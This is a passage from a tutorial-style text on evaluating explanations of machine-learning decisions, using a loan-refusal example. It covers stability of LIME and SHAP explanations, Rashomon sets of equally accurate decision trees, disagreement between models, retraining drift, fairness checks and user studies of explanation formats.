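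Some changes come from the explanation method. The gradients of a neural network are often noisy, so an explanation based on them can change faster than the model's output. Subhash and colleagues cite evidence that averaging the explanations of nearby inputs can make explanations more stable and more faithful. But near a sharp threshold, averaging would mix the reasons for Ana's refusal with the explanations for approved applicants.

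Max-sensitivity measures the worst case, so one odd neighbour can determine it, and some researchers prefer the average change. But an attacker can search for that neighbour. Subhash and colleagues describe how edits too faint to see could move the heatmap for a medical image away from a tumour without changing the model's prediction. A test with random edits would probably miss such edits.

### Why stability needs other checks

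Suppose the lender told every refused applicant that debt mattered most, employment second and payment history third. This explanation would be perfectly stable on all three tests but wrong about Carla, whose only problem is a missed payment.

Subhash and colleagues therefore recommend making explanations as stable as possible while meeting a minimum standard of fidelity. The tester should measure fidelity on the same cases as stability, and also randomise the model to check that the explanation changes, as it should. The test cases should include pairs that need different explanations. Ana and Carla received the same decision, but their sufficient reasons share no features, so a method that gives them the same letter has failed.

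### Running the method again

Copying a path from a tree or adding up a scorecard involves no randomness, but LIME fits its surrogate to randomly altered copies of the input. *S-LIME* (2021) describes 100 runs of LIME on one case from a breast cancer dataset, each selecting five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures of stability across repeated runs. The variables stability index is the number of features two runs share, divided by the number each run selects, averaged over all pairs of runs. If three runs select {debt, employment}, {debt, employment} and {debt, payment history}, the pairs share 100%, 50% and 50% of their features, so the index is 67%. The coefficients stability index measures whether the features' weights also stay similar across runs.

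SHAP explanations can also vary between runs, because SHAP usually fills in unknown features from a sample of other people's data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each case with the same model, using samples of 100 people. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit lending dataset, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. On two smaller datasets, the feature that most often ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs.

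Some measures of stability can miss changes in which features rank highest. Hwang and colleagues set reference levels for disagreement using randomised explanations. Almost no comparisons exceeded the reference level when disagreement was measured by the distance between the lists of numbers, but for the same lending model, 49% did when it was measured by which features were in the top three. Small changes can reorder features with similar values. If debt contributes 0.101 and employment 0.100, a change of 0.002 can reverse their order, which would change a letter that names only the main reason. High model confidence did not guarantee a stable explanation either.

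A more stable variant of SHAP shows why stability has to be tested together with fidelity. The variant replaced the sample with a few cluster averages, which greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on the same lending data, its top three features differed from those of a full-data reference by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. Hwang and colleagues note that using averages also changes what SHAP measures, so the difference is not entirely an error.

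With only three yes-or-no features, the lender can calculate the Shapley values from all eight combinations instead of sampling. For larger models, Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs.

### Replacing the tree with an equivalent one

The equivalent tree that asks about debt first looks like this:

```
High debt (D)?
├─ no  → Missed payment (M)?
│        ├─ yes → decline
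│        └─ no  → approve
└─ yes → Short employment (S)?
         ├─ yes → decline
         └─ no  → Missed payment (M)?
                  ├─ yes → decline
                  └─ no  → approve
```

Every applicant gets the same decision, but the refused applicants in the example get different paths.

| Applicant | Path when the tree asks M first | Path when the tree asks D first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | No M, D, S | D, S |
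| Ben | M | D, S |
| Carla | M | No D, M |

Carla's explanation grows from one condition to two, and the added condition, low debt, did not contribute to her refusal. Ben's two explanations have nothing in common. The full list of sufficient reasons is the same for both trees because it depends only on their decisions. But the lender would have to give Ben both of his reasons, since shortening his path gives a different reason in each tree.

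Some measures of importance also depend on the order of the questions. McTavish and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that requires two conditions, each true half the time. Gini importance, which measures how well each question separates the outcomes, is twice as high for the second question as for the first. Swapping the questions reverses the ranking without changing any prediction. Permutation importance and SHAP depend only on the model's outputs, so the order doesn't affect them.

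### The Rashomon set

Equally accurate models can also make different decisions. Researchers call the set of near-optimal models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If f* is the best model and Obj is the quantity that training minimises, the set contains every model f for which

Obj(f) ≤ Obj(f*) + ε,

where ε is the permitted loss. McTavish and colleagues define Obj for trees as the error rate plus 0.01 per leaf, and set ε to 0.02. If the lender's data contain no exceptions to its policy, the original tree scores 0.04 and the debt-first tree 0.05, so both belong to the set.

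McTavish and colleagues counted every such tree of depth three or less on four real datasets. The figures are averages over five splits of the data.

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Trees with different decision logic |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (whether people accept an offer) | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast tumours) | 24,052 | 4,657 |

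Roughly four-fifths or more of the trees duplicate the logic of another tree. Even without the duplicates, a lender with data like these would have dozens or thousands of defensible policies.

Deeper trees allow even more near-optimal models. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster search for them and uses it on trees of depth five. On each of two datasets, the search found more than a million trees that were better than the best one from an earlier approximate method. On one of these datasets, which has 472 yes-or-no features, it took 35 seconds under one setting, while an exact method took more than 34 hours. Where exact results were available, the search recovered at least 98% of the near-optimal trees on average.

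### How far equally good models disagree

Different algorithms for fitting additive models can produce different curves with the same accuracy. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested whether explanations of individual predictions also differ between models. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, kept only the cases where all five made the same prediction, and compared their SHAP feature rankings. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, and 76.8% differed in at least one of the top three features.

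Pairs of tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.68, while pairs of one tree-based and one linear model averaged 0.42. On income data, sex was often among the top three features for logistic regression, but not for XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. An auditor could therefore reach different conclusions about two models that made the same predictions.

However, logistic regression was slightly less accurate than XGBoost, averaging 79.2% compared with 82.7%. Thackshanaramana also reports a perfect correlation between XGBoost models trained with different random seeds, and concludes that training randomness explains none of the disagreement. But XGBoost's default settings include no random sampling, so the two runs probably built the same model. In a separate comparison, pairs of neural networks fell below the 0.5 threshold 34.4% of the time, compared with 10.0%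 for pairs of tree-based models and 6.7% for pairs of linear models.

Correlated features make some disagreement unavoidable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that a ranking of such features cannot be faithful to each model, the same for every equally good model, and free of ties. Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio carry almost the same information, and one good model relies more on income while another relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and second for the other, so it cannot be the same for both. Their survey found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

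A different ranking does not prove that two models work differently inside. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats disagreement between attributions as inconclusive evidence that they do. For small trees, a tester can compare the logic directly.

### What to do about the disagreement

Researchers have proposed showing the range of explanations, reporting only what most models agree on, or using the disagreement to choose a model.

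The Rashomon importance distribution shows the range of a feature's importance by recording how often the feature has each level of importance across the Rashomon set and across resampled datasets. McTavish and colleagues found that duplicate trees distort this distribution by giving extra weight to policies that have many equivalent trees. In a simulation where the true importances were known, removing the duplicates brought the estimates closer to them for all three features.

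Caraker and colleagues train the model at least 25 times, average each feature's attributions, and call two features tied if the difference between their averages could be noise. If income's attribution exceeds the debt ratio's by 0.02 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 over 25 models, the test statistic is 0.02 / (0.10/√25) = 1. This is below the cut-off of 1.96, so the report should not rank one feature above the other. The average is more useful to a scientist than to Ana, because it may not describe the model that refused her.

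**Stability can help choose a model or flag cases for review.** *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) suggests using stability to choose among comparably accurate models. Thackshanaramana scores each case by the average correlation between the models' explanations, and suggests sending low-scoring cases to a person. When a case scored above 0.7 across four models, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5.

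Heile and colleagues argue that people often can't state all their requirements before training. With the whole set of trees available, a lender could use domain knowledge to search for one that uses only records the lender can verify, or that treats groups more equally. *VAR* (2025) mentions interactive tools for browsing sets of trees and additive models.

For a lender, choosing an interpretable model this way seems the best of these options. The lender changes the policy itself and then explains that policy exactly, so it avoids selecting explanations because they look plausible. The lender should still record why it chose that tree, because an applicant whom another good tree would have approved has grounds to ask.

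### Retraining on new data

Retraining the model can make the advice in Ana's letter out of date. If she pays her debt down from £9,000 to £8,000 but the retrained model's threshold is £7,000, the lender refuses her again.

Stefanowski warns that explanations can become outdated in this way, and that existing measures mostly describe a single point in time. One approach he describes groups similar cases, finds a shared counterfactual for each group, and compares the direction of its recommended change before and after the data shift. If the old advice was mainly to reduce debt and the new advice is mainly to stay longer in a job, the directions will differ sharply.

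A change in explanations could come from new applicants or from the new model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) separates these causes by keeping one model unchanged while training others on each later period. A lender could do the same by explaining the old and new models' predictions for the same set of old applications, then explaining the old model's predictions for new applications.

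*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* converts the difference between two models' explanations, d, into a score of 1/(1 + d). A difference of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8, but the score depends on the units used for d. For refusal letters, a more useful measure would be the share of past recommendations that would still lead to approval. If the new model would approve 70 of 100 applicants who followed their letters, the lender should put an expiry date on its advice or honour the old threshold for a time.

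Before trying to stabilise explanations, the lender should find out where the variation comes from. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining usually caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP when datasets were small, and less when they were large. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found that changing the training seed of models for online courses moved feature importance much more than changing the explanation method's seed, so using more samples for the explanation method would not have fixed the variation from training.

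### Differences between groups

Subhash and colleagues' homogeneity property applies to stability as well as fidelity. If the main reason stays the same between runs for 98% of applicants in a large group but only 60% in a small one, two in five people in the small group could get a different main reason if the lender reruns the method. The tester should report each group separately and include enough cases from the smaller group to tell a real difference from chance.

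A second test changes only a protected attribute, such as sex, and leaves the rest of the file alone. Subhash and colleagues give a condition for this from Dai and colleagues:

E(x) − E(x′) ≈ f(x) − f(x′).

The explanation should change about as much as the model's output. If changing Ana's recorded sex changes the reasons she is given but not her score, the explanation method is at fault. If her score changes too, a faithful explanation should reveal that, and making the letters identical would conceal discrimination. The test does not detect indirect discrimination through features that stand in for sex, because it holds those features fixed.

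Caraker and colleagues show that when features are correlated, audits for such stand-ins can reach opposite conclusions after the model is retrained. An auditor who clears one version should therefore repeat the audit on the next.

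## Testing explanations with people

A faithful, complete, short and stable explanation can still fail because people misread it. Ana might take "short employment" to mean part-time hours and ask her manager for longer shifts. The lender would find this out only by testing the letter on people.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classify evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

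| Level | What happens | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users, often experts, do the real task or part of it | Refused applicants act on their letters and reapply |
| Human-grounded | Other people do a simplified task | Online volunteers predict the lender's decisions on invented applicants |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part, and a formula stands in for quality | A computer counts the conditions in each letter |

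Tests on real tasks give the strongest evidence but take the most time and effort. The lender might wait a year to find out how many applicants followed the advice in their letters and got a loan. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend human-written explanations as a baseline for such tests. The lender could check whether its automatic letters help applicants as much as letters from an experienced loan officer.

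They consider formulas most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. For example, counting the conditions in a letter is a good measure of ease of use only if people find shorter letters easier to use. Formulas may also be reasonable when a method is still immature or an experiment would be unethical.

### How often researchers involve people

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers and found that 22% tested explanations on people, while a third offered only convincing examples. Only 23% of the user studies, or roughly 16 papers, involved domain experts.

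Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, but only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128 included a human study, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

This figure is a minimum, because they did not read the other 18,001 papers. Their search phrases also leave out "user study", a very common name for such work. The estimate of one in five is more reliable for leading conferences, since Nauta and colleagues read every paper they counted. The share for the whole field is probably lower, but nobody has measured it well.

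The studies that Suh and colleagues did find were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many just asked people whether an explanation was "explainable", or compared it with an obviously bad one that contained grammatical errors. Some studies also test people who lack the relevant knowledge. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 papers for this reason. For example, people with no medical background evaluated a system for predicting breast cancer.

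### Simulation tasks

In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what would change it.

Suppose volunteers read Ana's letter, which gives high debt and short employment as the reasons, and then predict the lender's decision for all eight possible applicants. A volunteer who assumes that the lender declines only people with both problems gets five right, as does one who ignores the letter and always answers "decline". A volunteer who also reads Carla's letter, which names the missed payment, can get all eight right.

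The example shows why a simulation test needs a comparison group without explanations. The test also needs new cases, because Ana's letter reveals the decision in her own case. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what a refused applicant has to do, but the rules of the task matter. If volunteers may change only one feature, Ben's case has no correct answer.

### Early experiments on size and format

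Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and rules, and found that people answered questions fastest and most accurately with tables. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each, so the lender's policy would need at most eight rows.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), by Lage and colleagues, varied the size of rule sets, the number of newly defined terms and how often conditions were repeated. For example, a lender could define "stretched" as having high debt and short employment, then write "decline if stretched". This shortens the rule, but the reader has to learn a new term. Lage and colleagues expected people to be faster with named terms than with repeated conditions. They found that new terms affected performance more than repetition did.

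*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, with its weights shown or hidden. Its predictions were the same in every version, so only the presentation could affect the results.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. However, they did not follow its predictions more closely than other people did, even though it was more accurate than they were. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's large errors. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model's inflated prices for two apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

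The likely reason is information overload. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layouts, the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights were also better at correcting the errors in an experiment where they estimated the price themselves before seeing the model. A lender that wants its staff to catch mistakes could flag unusual files and ask them for their own judgement before showing the model's.

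### Weights, rules or both

Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether rules or weights are easier to use. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared them in an experiment in which 340 people tried to predict how a neural network had classified wines or mushrooms. The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that nobody could rely on what they knew about poisonous mushrooms.

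One group received the weights of a linear surrogate, another received a decision tree, and a third received one or the other at random in each trial. Participants first did 40 forward trials, in which guessing would give 50% accuracy. They had the explanation on screen in some of these trials and worked from memory in the others, and they learned the network's answer after each one. They then did 40 counterfactual trials, changing one of six attributes to try to get the other class.

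The table shows where weights and rules differed significantly.

| Task | Data | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, from memory | Wine | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Forward, explanation on screen | Mushrooms | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Counterfactual | Wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Neither format was better overall. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that weights suited the wine data and rules suited the mushroom data because the relationships in the wine data were closer to linear. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree. Participants in the mixed group, who received both formats, still had to decide which way of reasoning to use.

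Trees were hard to remember. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine, whereas hiding the weights made no significant difference. In an earlier study, 24 students thought aloud while doing the same tasks. Some students using weights remembered only whether each attribute counted for or against a class, which can be enough for a good guess. Following a tree from memory requires remembering the right attribute and threshold at every step, and one student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

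For the lender, this suggests the best format depends on where people will use it. A refused applicant can keep the letter and reread it, so a rule that is hard to memorise may still work well. A clerk who answers questions by phone might do better with a scorecard.

Larger explanations did not significantly lower accuracy. This result need not contradict the apartment experiments, where the difference in size was greater. The linear surrogate had three or six weights and the tree had a depth of two or three, whereas the apartment model had two or eight features.

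The counterfactual scores partly reflect the quality of the surrogates. A change counted as correct only if the neural network changed its answer, but participants read a surrogate that matched the network on 90% of the cases. Someone could correctly move a value past a threshold in the tree and still fail because the network switched classes at a different value. The lender would not have this problem because its tree is the model.

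The experiment also cannot show that any format was better than no explanation, because even in the trials from memory, people had already seen the explanation and could also learn from the feedback. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed questions about how to read the display, so the results apply only to people who understood the format from the start.

### How much fidelity people need

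In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set fidelity at exact levels and kept everything else the same, unlike the music-recommender experiment by Kulesza and colleagues. Their 200 participants viewed jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each Class A curve contained a peak and each Class B curve a valley, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size.

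A heatmap highlighted part of each curve. For the 100% fidelity group, it marked the stretch with the peak or valley. For the other groups, the researchers moved the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. The heatmap didn't show the class, so people had to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

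| Fidelity | Average accuracy | People who could name the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% fidelity than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7.

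Baer and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a threshold, because lowering fidelity from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference to people's accuracy. A simpler interpretation is that accuracy had almost no room left to fall, since the 70% group was already at 54.4% and guessing gives 50%. Their test could rule out a further drop of ten points, but such a drop would have put people well below chance.

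In the full-fidelity group, 23 of the 51 people reached at least 80% accuracy, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the right pattern afterwards. The rest may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or been unable to put the rule into words. Some people in every group described only the highlighting, not the curve. As in the apartment experiments, the explanation may have drawn attention away from the case itself.

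The percentages describe the overlap between two stretches of a curve, so they are not a standard for other formats. The experiment also had no group without a heatmap, so it cannot show whether the least faithful heatmaps were useless or misleading.

### Why satisfaction ratings are weak evidence

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is easier than testing them, but their answers can be wrong. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of people at full fidelity agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% at 70% fidelity and 37% at 55% fidelity, although these two groups predicted its decisions little better than chance.

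Participants rated five aspects of the explanations, including how complete and how helpful they were. These ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with accuracy (at most 0.24 on average). At full fidelity, the correlations with accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, but in the other groups most were close to zero. If this exploratory result holds elsewhere, ratings are least informative when explanations are unfaithful and a warning would be most useful.

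Some researchers suspect that almost any explanation pleases people more than none. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found in a small study of a nutrition app that empty explanations raised trust about as much as real ones. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tried to show that the same is true of satisfaction. Online workers practiced chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves. One group received no explanations, another received empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third received useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

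The score for each puzzle was

1 / √(number of moves × seconds taken).

Two moves in 30 seconds score 0.129, and two moves in 48 seconds score 0.102.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between their three groups, and the people who received no explanations may even have been the most satisfied. The researchers suggest that the explanations annoyed people by interrupting the practice puzzles. Their data do not support their claim to have demonstrated that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality.

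The study does support the narrower point that a satisfaction survey alone can miss a difference in test performance. People who received useful explanations scored significantly higher on the test than people who received empty ones, but the two groups' satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly. With only about 30 people in each group, the survey could have missed a real difference in satisfaction.

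The test scores have limits too. People given the useful explanations did not score significantly better than people given none. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts for being unfinished, taking more than five minutes or containing more than ten mistakes. Removing poor attempts can distort a comparison if one group makes more of them. And the test measured how well people had learned chess tactics rather than how well they understood the program.

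Preferences still matter, since people may not read a letter they dislike. But a preference for a format, such as the finance professionals' preference for the directional rule, is not evidence that the format helps people.

### Language models as judges

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as substitutes. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP and LIME. It scored them from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much an explanation helps someone decide what to do). They told it to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user.

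To check the language model's ratings, 48 people rated explanations of predictions about one telephone customer. For the main comparison, the researchers averaged the ratings for each of four text explanations on each of the eight qualities, which produced 32 pairs of scores. The rank correlation between people's scores and the language model's was 0.69.

That figure probably overstates how useful the ratings are. If people and the language model both tend to score clarity higher than actionability, the 32 pairs will correlate even if they disagree about which explanation is clearest. Someone choosing a format needs to know which explanation is better on a given quality. Correlations for individual qualities ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, where the language model ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order to people. With only four explanations, none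 of these figures is reliable.

The faithfulness ratings are even less useful. For SHAP and LIME, they had a correlation of −0.13 with the results of a deletion test. The language model could not run the models whose explanations it was rating. The prompt also named the method behind each explanation, so a high score for SHAP may partly reflect text about SHAP in the language model's training data.

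Even a system that imitated human ratings perfectly would share their weaknesses, so Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues propose using their system to screen large numbers of explanations, not to replace human studies.

Language models can also do simulation tasks, as they did in *Pando*. This is better than asking them for a rating because their answers can be checked against the model being explained. But a language model might follow a 42-feature equation that no applicant would read, so its success shows that an explanation contains the necessary information without showing that people can use it.

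### A model of how people reason

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a cognitive model, a program that imitates the steps people take when they use an explanation. It stores each weight or threshold as a separate memory, whose strength depends mainly on

ln Σ (1/√tⱼ),

where tⱼ is the time since each use. A threshold that someone read 4 and 100 seconds ago has a strength of ln(0.5 + 0.1) = −0.5. If they read it only once, 100 seconds ago, the strength is ln(0.1) = −2.3, so they are more likely to forget it.

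The program then chooses a reasoning strategy by weighing accuracy against effort:

value = chance of being right − γ × seconds needed.

Here γ is how much accuracy that person would give up to save one second. Suppose estimating from weights is right 75% of the time and takes 11 seconds, while following a tree is right 72% of the time and takes 9 seconds. If γ is 0.02, the values are 0.53 and 0.54, so the program follows the tree even though it is less accurate. In the simulations of the mixed group, the program chose the tree for this kind of reason.

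Across 12 experimental conditions, the program's accuracy in forward simulation correlated with people's at 0.91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For counterfactual simulation, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error 5.5 points. However, the researchers had tuned the program to the same participants' answers, so these results show only that it can reproduce their behaviour. They don't test whether it can predict how new people would handle a new format. The program also covers only rules and linear weights so far.

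The program is most promising for preparing experiments. If it repeatedly fails to recall the third threshold in a tree, a designer can shorten the tree before recruiting participants. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using it to form such hypotheses, and say that tests with real users must follow.

### A test plan

To find out whether applicants would understand a scorecard better than rules, the lender should recruit people who might apply for a loan and show them the files of invented applicants whom the software has declined. For each file, participants name the smallest change they think would lead to approval, and the lender runs the software to check the answer. Participants may change more than one feature, so cases like Ben's have a solution. They should keep the explanation in front of them, as real applicants would.

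The lender needs four groups, assigned at random.

| Group | What participants receive with each file |
|---|---|
| Rules | The lender's two grounds for refusal |
| Scorecard | The real points and threshold |
| No explanation | The decision only |
| Wrong explanation | A scorecard that swaps the points for missed payments and high debt |

The group without an explanation shows how well people do with common sense alone. If the other groups score no higher, their explanations have not helped.

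Giving some participants a wrong scorecard tests whether people use what they read. An applicant might have a missed payment and high debt but long employment. Under the real scorecard, clearing the missed payment leads to approval but clearing the debt does not, and the wrong scorecard reverses this. If people given the wrong scorecard do as well as people given the real one, success at the task does not depend on the explanation. The two scorecards must look equally professional, and the lender should tell participants about the deception afterwards.

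The main outcome is the share of proposed changes that lead to approval. The lender can also record how long people take and whether they notice a mistake planted in a file, because real applicants need to spot errors in their own records. It should report satisfaction ratings separately instead of averaging them with accuracy.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × 7.85 × σ² / δ²,

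where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 0.173 and recruited about 50 people per group, but the spread at full fidelity turned out to be 0.237. With the larger figure, detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes about 90 people per group, or 360 in total. Detecting five points takes about 350 per group. Asking each person more questions makes their score more precise, but 20 answers from one person do not replace 20 people.

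Before collecting data, the lender should write down which groups it will compare and whose answers it will exclude. It should then report the results with and without the exclusions.

If one format does clearly better, the lender can compare the formats on real applicants by randomly sending some of them rules and others a scorecard, then checking how many of those who reapply are approved. The conditions with a wrong explanation or none have to stay in the experiment with invented files, because the law entitles real applicants to the true reasons.
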